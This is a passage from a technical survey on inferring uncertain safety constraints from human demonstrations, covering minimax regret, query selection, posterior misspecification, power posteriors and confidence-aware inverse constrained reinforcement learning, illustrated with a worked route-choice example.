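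The paper also claimed that the algorithm is exact for rectangular sets, but Rigter (2022) retracted this claim in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Each gap contains V*, which depends on the transitions at every later state, so an adversary that picks a new model at each step can combine gaps that no single model produces. Rigter considers the error minor in practice because uncertainties are rarely independent across states. The method does not include constraints, so an agent with a credible set would still need something like the commitment program.

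### When violations have a price

Suppose the designer allows the agent to use a forbidden route but subtracts 20 from its reward each time. A policy's value now depends on which constraint is true, so the equivalence proof no longer applies. For the 99 per cent set, the agent's options include:

| Rule | Policy | Worst value in the set | Maximum regret | Expected value | Chance that a trip uses a forbidden route |
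|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | D every time | 3 | 7 | 2.8 | 0.010 |
| Minimax regret | A on 10% of trips, otherwise D | 1.7 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 0.039 |
| Highest expected value | B every time | −12 | 22 | 6.0 | 0.100 |

The last two columns use the full posterior, including HD.

If the agent takes A with probability x and D otherwise, its expected reward before penalties is 3 + 7x. Its regret is 7 − 7x under H0 and 5 − 7x + 20x under HA. As x increases, the first falls and the second rises, and they are equal at x = 0.1. Using B or C as well doesn't help, because the penalty under HB or HC would outweigh the extra reward.

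Minimax regret raises the reward by 0.7 if nothing is forbidden, but if A is forbidden, the agent breaks the rule on a tenth of its trips. That would be acceptable with a budget of 0.2 but not with a budget of 0. A designer who chose a credible set to prevent violations should not treat minimax regret as a less cautious way to do the same thing.

The result also depends on the size of the penalty, which may be hard to justify. For a penalty p of at least 15, minimax regret uses A on a fraction 2/p of trips. With a penalty of 100, that is 2 per cent of trips, and as the penalty grows the policy approaches always taking D. Maximin takes D for every penalty above 15, the sum of the three multipliers found earlier. The expected-value rule instead switches options as the penalty grows, taking B for penalties between 10 and about 33, C up to 100, and D above that.

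Like maximin, minimax regret ignores the posterior probabilities within the set. If further demonstrations reduced the probability of HA from 0.30 to 0.03 and the set stayed the same, the agent would still take A on 10 per cent of trips. The probabilities affect the plan only by determining which hypotheses fall within the cut-off. With the 85 per cent set (H0 and HA), the agent would take A on 10 per cent of trips and B on the rest, and its maximum regret would drop from 6.3 to 1.8. An agent that trusts its posterior and has a credible penalty for violations has little reason to ignore the probabilities. The expected-value rule uses them, but at the junction it accepts a 10 per cent chance of violating a constraint on every trip.

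A further objection is that regret depends on options the agent never uses. Suppose route B, which the agent wasn't using, closes. The maximin choice is still D. But if A is forbidden, the best remaining route is now C, worth 6, so the regret under HA falls by 2. The two regrets are now equal at x = 0.2, so the minimax-regret agent uses A twice as often.

Decision theorists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who cares about missed opportunities can defend it, since closing B reduces what the agent could have gained under HA. It is harder to defend as a safety rule, because closing an unused route doubled the agent's chance of taking a forbidden one.

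### Choosing what to ask

These objections matter less when the agent uses regret only to choose a question. Regan and Boutilier tested this with questions about whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least some amount. One strategy was to ask about the most uncertain reward. In another, the choice also depended on how often the minimax regret policy, or its strongest rival, would collect that reward.

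In random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, the second strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It left 68 per cent of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the reward intervals, compared with 16 per cent for the first strategy. Most of the remaining uncertainty didn't affect the decision. On a problem of allocating computing resources, the second strategy asked about only 12 per cent of the state-action pairs, while a similar strategy based on maximin asked about 68 per cent. Except during the first few questions, the second strategy's policies also had better worst-case values in the random MDPs, because it had asked about the rewards that mattered.

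Zhang, Durfee and Singh apply minimax regret to uncertain constraints. Their household robot treats every unknown feature as locked (not to be changed). Before it acts, it can interrupt its user once to ask about up to k features.

Many features aren't worth asking the user about. In one example, the robot has to reach a switch in another room. The quickest route crosses a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door and perhaps moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are irrelevant, because no optimal policy would change them, whatever the user allowed.

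To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if it could change every unknown feature, and notes which ones it changes. It then locks different combinations of these features and plans again, adding any new features that the resulting policies change. It stops when it has covered every combination of the listed features. It can skip a combination if an earlier policy, found with fewer features locked, already leaves the features in that combination unchanged. In the switch example this rules out 11 of 16 combinations.

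The robot next compares possible questions. Let F be the set of features the user would allow it to change, and let u(q, F) be the value of the best policy it knows is safe after asking question q. The maximum regret of the question is

MR(q) = max over q′ and F of [ u(q′, F) − u(q, F) ]

where q′ is any other question about k features. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

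Suppose the agent at the junction knows that D is allowed, may ask about one other route, and treats the permissions for A, B and C as independent. If it asks about A, the worst case is that A is forbidden and B is allowed. The agent must then take D and earn 3, but it could have earned 8 by asking about B, so the maximum regret is 5. If it asks about B or C, the worst case is that the route it asks about is forbidden and A is allowed, so the maximum regret is 10 − 3 = 7. The agent therefore asks about A.

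The independence assumption, which Zhang and colleagues make for simplicity, overstates the regret here. Under the five hypotheses at most one route is forbidden, so if the agent learns that A is forbidden, it also learns that B is safe, and it takes B and earns 8. If A is allowed, it takes A and earns 10. In both cases it does as well as a fully informed agent, so the maximum regret of asking about A is 0, compared with 2 for B and 4 for C. Under the posterior, asking about A raises the expected reward from 3 to 9.4, with no risk of violation if the answer is truthful and the hypotheses cover every possibility.

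Comparing all questions is slow when there are many relevant features. Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot can find the worst case for a question by checking only the policies from its earlier search. They also give two ways to rule out questions without evaluating them. One drops features that can't affect the best question, and the other drops any question that can't be better than one already evaluated.

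The tests used 1,500 random six-by-six grids in which a robot had to reach a switch, and the best route usually crossed some of ten carpets. The minimax-regret method always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and was much faster than searching every combination of relevant features. A greedy method that built up its question a few features at a time did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few features. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When the robot could ask about almost all of them, even random questions worked well. The minimax-regret method also gave better average results than the greedy method when the user's answers were random, except when nearly all the answers were yes or nearly all were no.

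The robot uses regret only to choose its questions. Its final policy still changes only features that the robot knows are free, so a poor question can't make the robot unsafe. The designer can therefore use a rough approximation to choose questions without weakening the safety guarantee.

### Asking when no policy is safe

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe policy. With all five hypotheses in the credible set and a budget of 0, the agent at the junction has no safe policy. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. Its robot assigns a probability to each feature being free, and tries to minimise the expected number of questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

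In one of their examples, two paths lead to the goal. Both require a shared feature to be free, and each also requires one other feature to be free. The shared feature is free with probability 0.5, and each of the others with probability 0.6. A robot that checks the most promising path first, starting with the feature most likely to be free, needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the shared feature first reduces this to 1.7, because learning that it isn't free rules out both paths.

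Finding the best sequence of questions is intractable in general, so Zhang and colleagues choose one question at a time, using two lists. The first contains the features each candidate policy would change. No safe policy exists if every candidate must change at least one locked feature. The second contains the minimal groups of features that would block every policy if they were all locked. The robot has a safe policy once it knows that at least one feature in each group is free. Each answer shortens one of the lists. In their tests, the number of questions was close to the smallest possible.

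The question that best reduces the number of questions asked can differ from the one that minimises regret. If the permissions at the junction were independent, an agent trying to ask as few questions as possible would ask about D first, because D has a 99 per cent chance of being allowed. It would probably find a safe route at once, but that route has the lowest reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robot with questions left can then use the earlier method to look for a better policy. Under the five hypotheses, at most one route is forbidden, so asking about any route is enough to find a safe one, and the agent can ask about A first.

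## Checking the guarantee when the posterior may be wrong

A claim that a policy satisfies every constraint in a 95 per cent credible set depends on the posterior used to build the set. An evaluator can check that the policy satisfies those constraints by computing its expected cost under each hypothesis in the set, but this doesn't test whether the set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true constraint. That figure may be wrong because the true constraint is not among the hypotheses considered, people don't behave as the model assumes, the demonstrations repeat one another, or the computation missed part of the posterior.

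### When the true constraint is not on the list

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Their posterior probabilities add up to 1 even if all of them are false, so a high probability doesn't show that a hypothesis fits the data well.

The traveller's 25 trips in the first section are an example. Each of the five hypotheses forbids at most one route. Under the same model (β = 0.5 and a penalty of 2.5), a rule that forbids both A and B makes the trips 16 times as likely as "nothing is forbidden" does. If the designer had included this rule with the same prior as the others, its posterior probability would have been 0.90. An agent that satisfies only H0 and HA takes route B, which would break this rule on every trip.

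An evaluator could have noticed a problem without guessing the missing rule by running a posterior predictive check, which means simulating demonstrations from the posterior and seeing whether the real ones look unusual in comparison. The traveller took route D three times, but if nothing is forbidden, the model predicts only about 0.5 trips by D in 25. Averaged over the five hypotheses, the chance of three or more trips by D is about 3 per cent.

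Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use poor fit as an automatic warning in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot infers a person's objective together with β, which measures how closely the person sticks to maximising reward. A high β explains the behaviour if the right objective is on the robot's list, but if nothing on the list fits, the behaviour looks random and β is low for every objective. The robot can stop and ask for help when the most probable β is below a set level for all of them.

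In one example, a robot arm learned how to move a cup from a shelf to a table, using features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated demonstration that kept the cup near the table gave a high β, and a noisier human one gave a moderately high β. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, the posterior spread almost evenly over the objectives at the lowest values of β.

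The warning can fail. Bobu and colleagues note that a robot with a rich list of hypotheses can explain almost any single demonstration fairly well, and so can mistake a missing feature for noise. It may take many varied demonstrations to reveal that no single hypothesis explains them all.

### When people do not behave as the model assumes

A low β may also mean that the person is careless. For the 25 trips, a β of 0.25 explains the data about 55 times as well as 0.5 does, and it rearranges the posterior. The table gives the probabilities computed from those trips, which differ slightly from the round numbers of the running example:

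| β | H0 | HA | HB | HC | HD | Route for the 90% set, budget 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | C |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.11 | A |

If a careful traveller rarely took A, that would be evidence for HA. But a careless traveller would have taken A only about half the time anyway, so HA loses its support and the agent takes the route it previously had most reason to avoid.

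We can't tell from the trips whether the traveller is careless and has one rule or is careful and must avoid both A and B, because the two explanations fit about equally well, within a factor of three. If an evaluator gives equal prior weight to both values of β and to all six rules, only route D is at least 90 per cent safe, and its reward is 3.

This ambiguity is well known for rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward function and how the person acts on it. It also cites Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a model of perfectly optimal demonstrators is not robust to any error. The noisily rational model used here is robust to many kinds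 of error, but no standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

*LESS is More* (2020) shows that inference with the noisily rational model also depends heavily on which trajectories the analyst includes when normalising the probabilities. Suppose route A has two equivalent lanes and the analyst lists them separately. The predicted share of trips on A then rises from 65 to 79 per cent, so 13 trips out of 25 on A look like strong evidence of a ban. With β at 0.5, listing the lanes separately raises the posterior probability of HA from 0.30 to 0.99.

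Inference methods rest on different assumptions. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists a known reward and infallible experts among the field's common assumptions. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the assumption of infallible experts by requiring demonstrators to stay within budget only on average.

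| Method | Reward | Demonstrators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | known | noisily rational, never break the constraint | one set of constraints |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | known | noisily rational, incur a penalty for violations | posterior |
| Papadimitriou and Brown | known except for the penalties | trajectories may be poor, but a person ranks them in groups | most probable constraint |
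| Gaurav and colleagues | known | optimal or nearly so, within a preset budget on average | one cost function |
| Lindner and colleagues | not needed | within every budget on average | hull of safe policies |
| Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues | known | optimal and infallible | one constraint at a chosen confidence |

If a Bayesian method assumes that nobody breaks the rule, a single violation permanently rules out the true hypothesis. The traveller used all four routes, so Scobee and Sastry's likelihood would give H0 a probability of 1. An evaluator can test for this problem by removing each demonstration in turn and checking whether any ruled-out hypothesis regains probability.

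To test the other assumptions, one can repeat the inference with a different β, a slightly different reward and a different list of trajectories, and see whether the chosen policy changes. Some methods also provide a measure of misfit. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 method generates rewarding behaviour that the demonstrators avoided, tried to recover the position of a wall from one demonstration by a simulated robot. Misfit here is how far the demonstration is from satisfying certain optimality equations. It was larger for a four-legged robot than for the other robots, and the method placed the wall at −2.05 instead of −3. This error made the constraint stricter, but it could have made it looser.

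A posterior that is right for the demonstrator can still be wrong for the agent if the two move differently. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that, under idealised conditions, demonstrations reveal the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. For a driver in a forest, these include the trees and the positions and speeds from which a crash is inevitable. In simulations with the same round obstacle, the inferred forbidden region was larger for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one.

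An agile agent that adopts a constraint learned from a sluggish vehicle will be too cautious, or may find no feasible policy. This usually reduces reward rather than safety, but a report should still describe how the demonstrators' vehicles or bodies differ from the agent's. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that every one of those constraints rules out.

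### When demonstrations repeat one another

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrations as if each were an independent choice. If the traveller chooses a route in the morning and takes the same one home out of habit, the second trip adds almost no information, and counting it as a separate choice makes the posterior too sharp.

A simple correction raises the likelihood to a power τ between 0 and 1:

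P_τ(h | data) ∝ P(h) P(data | h)^τ

*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) interprets this as an adjustment to the sample size. With τ = 0.5, the evidence is worth half as much. The round numbers of the running example show the effect. The priors there are equal, so each posterior probability becomes proportional to its square root:

| Evidence | H0 | HA | HB | HC | HD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
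| Full weight | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Half weight | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

At half weight, H0 is still the most probable hypothesis, but the credible sets grow. H0, HA and HB together hold 84 per cent of the probability instead of 95, so a 90 per cent set also needs HC. The agent then has to take route D, and its reward falls from 6 to 3. The first four hypotheses hold just under 95 per cent, so a 95 per cent set needs all five, and no policy satisfies all of their constraints. With a budget of 0.2, the reward at 90 per cent falls from 7.2 to 6.0, and there is still no feasible policy at 95 per cent.

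Even a milder discount would matter. When τ is 0.7, which is equivalent to counting every ten trips as seven, the 90 per cent set already needs HC.

Preference data can be highly redundant. Papadimitriou and Brown's method compares every pair of trajectories from different ranked groups. With three groups of ten trajectories, 30 judgements produce 300 comparisons, and the likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all 300 as if they were independent.

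One sign of this problem is a posterior that is nearly certain based on only a few people or sessions. The evaluator can leave out one person or session at a time and see how far the posterior moves. To choose τ, the evaluator can use a standard rule from survey sampling, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of demonstrations per person and ρ is the correlation between them. For example, five trips per person with a correlation of 0.25 give τ = 0.5.

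Testing predictions on new data won't identify the right τ. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that in moderate to large samples, changing τ hardly affects the posterior's predictions. The choice of τ has to be based on knowledge of how the designer collected the data. If that knowledge is poor, it is more useful to report the largest τ at which the chosen policy would no longer qualify.

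### When sampling misses a hypothesis

If there are too many hypotheses to list, the planner usually draws samples from the posterior and satisfies the ones it has drawn. With n independent draws, it misses a hypothesis of probability p with probability

(1 − p)^n

In the running example, HC has probability 0.04, so 50 draws miss it 13 per cent of the time, and it takes 74 draws to bring this below 5 per cent. If the agent is meant to use the 99 per cent set but the draws miss HC, it takes route C instead of D, and its probability of being safe falls from 99 to 96 per cent. HD has probability 0.01, so the planner needs 299 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

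These numbers are for independent draws, but the usual sampling methods move through the hypotheses in small steps, so successive draws resemble each other. *Tempering by Subsampling* (2014) defines the effective sample size as the number of draws divided by the autocorrelation time, which is the number of steps equivalent to one independent draw. If that time is 20 steps, the equivalent of 74 independent draws takes 1,480 steps.

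A sampler can report a large effective sample size even when it has missed a separate cluster of hypotheses. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) uses a similar measure for reweighted samples, and cautions that it shows how unevenly the weights are spread, not how accurate the posterior is. For one curved test distribution, the paper's reference sampler ran two chains from opposite sides. An evaluator of a constraint posterior can similarly start some chains at the hypotheses that would reduce the agent's reward the most.

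Fast approximations to the posterior should be checked against a slower, more reliable method. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this comparison in a small grid where the reward of one square is unknown. An agent that uses the average reward enters the square, because doing so is worth 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. A cautious agent that subtracts two posterior standard deviations lowers the 8.0 to 2.7 and goes around. If the approximation had made the posterior half as wide, the lowered value would have been about 5.35, and the cautious agent would have entered the square.

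Checking a finished policy takes fewer draws than finding every hypothesis. If a policy satisfies all of 59 independent draws from the posterior, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the policy satisfies at least 95 per cent of the posterior mass. The draws must be new, because the planner chose the policy to satisfy the old ones.

### Asking for a confidence level directly

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues designed confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning (CA-ICRL) so that users can set the confidence level λ themselves. Given λ and a set of demonstrations, the method returns a single constraint that is meant to be at least as strict as the true one with probability λ. At the junction, for example, a rule that forbids both A and B is at least as strict as the true constraint with probability 0.95.

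The method gives every trajectory a feasibility score φ between 0 and 1, which can be read as the share of people who would call the trajectory safe. It models uncertainty about φ with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown proportions. It uses the (1 − λ) quantile of this distribution as a cautious value φ*, so that φ is at least φ* with probability λ.

Suppose the distribution for some trajectory is Beta(9, 1) after eight observations in its favour and none against. The average score is 0.90. The cautious score is 0.87 at 70 per cent confidence and 0.77 at 90 per cent. With 48 favourable observations, the 90 per cent score rises to 0.95. Higher confidence makes the constraint stricter, and more favourable observations loosen it.

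A neural network produces the two parameters of the Beta distribution by comparing the trajectory with each demonstration and adding up fractional counts for and against. Training alternates between three steps:

1. Improve the agent's policy under the current constraint.
2. Adjust the network so that the demonstrations become more probable, using φ* as the feasibility score.
3. Recompute φ* at confidence λ.

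The user also sets a target reward for the policy, to judge whether there are enough demonstrations. With few demonstrations, the constraint is strict and the policy earns little. If the policy falls short of the target, the user collects more demonstrations and repeats the training. But the true constraint may rule out the target, in which case no number of demonstrations will be enough.

The experiments covered five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks based on recordings of human drivers, each repeated 50 times. At 70 per cent confidence, the share of trajectories that broke the true constraint fell below 30 per cent for every robot except a pendulum, where all the methods performed poorly. CA-ICRL generally had fewer violations and higher rewards than four earlier methods, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

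For a simulated walking robot at 80 per cent confidence, violations fell below 20 per cent with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward. The minimum number of demonstrations needed grew as the reward target rose from 1,000 to 2,000. In a separate test, using up to 20,000 demonstrations gave only slightly better results than using 300.

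These results are encouraging, but a violation rate doesn't measure the method's stated confidence. The learned constraint could be slightly too loose in every run and still lead to violations on only a fifth of trajectories. The stated confidence would then be 80 per cent, even though no learned constraint was as strict as the true one. A direct test would be to count how many of the 50 learned constraints were at least as strict as the true one. The quantile also applies to each trajectory separately, whereas the claim is about all of them together.

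Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. They scored 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories for each robot. CA-ICRL was better calibrated on four robots than an earlier method that learns a distribution over constraints, and about equal on the pendulum. This supports the feasibility scores, but not the confidence level itself. The highest confidence level in the experiments was 90 per cent, so the results don't directly support a 95 per cent claim.

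According to the paper, the method can't guarantee zero violations. It assumes a known reward and infallible experts, and it needs a simulator. It is also slow because it compares every new trajectory with every demonstration. The robot experiments took 80 hours on average.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has addressed some of these limits separately. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) is about choosing which demonstrations to collect. Its method draws several plausible constraints from a posterior, finds where the posterior is most uncertain, and requests a demonstration whose start and goal should lead the demonstrator past that place. In tests on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm, this method recovered the constraint more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. It still assumes that demonstrators never break the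 constraint and that each path is locally optimal.

Zhang and colleagues' method needs no further interaction with the environment, which they note CA-ICRL still requires. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier method. Across five simulated robots, violations were 35 to 97 per cent lower than with that earlier method. However, the new method returns a single estimate with no confidence level, and at an overlap of 0.71 the estimate could miss a sizeable part of the forbidden region, which a planner could then enter. The reward usually still has to be supplied, as in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025).

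### What a report of the guarantee should state

- **Hypotheses:** the full list with priors, and whether the demonstrations look typical of what the posterior predicts.
- **Demonstrators:** the assumed reward and β, the treatment of violations, any physical differences from the agent, and which changes to these assumptions would change the policy.
- **Evidence:** the number of people and sessions as well as demonstrations, and the discount at which the policy would no longer qualify.
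- **Computation:** the number of independent draws, where the chains started, and the smallest hypothesis they would find with 95 per cent probability.
- **Meaning of "95 per cent":** the cut-off rule, and whether the figure is an average over the posterior or holds whichever hypothesis is true.
- **Meaning of "satisfies":** whether the budget applies to every episode or only to the average, and the margins for solver tolerance and estimated costs.
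- **Exclusions:** every hypothesis outside the set that the policy would violate, with its probability.
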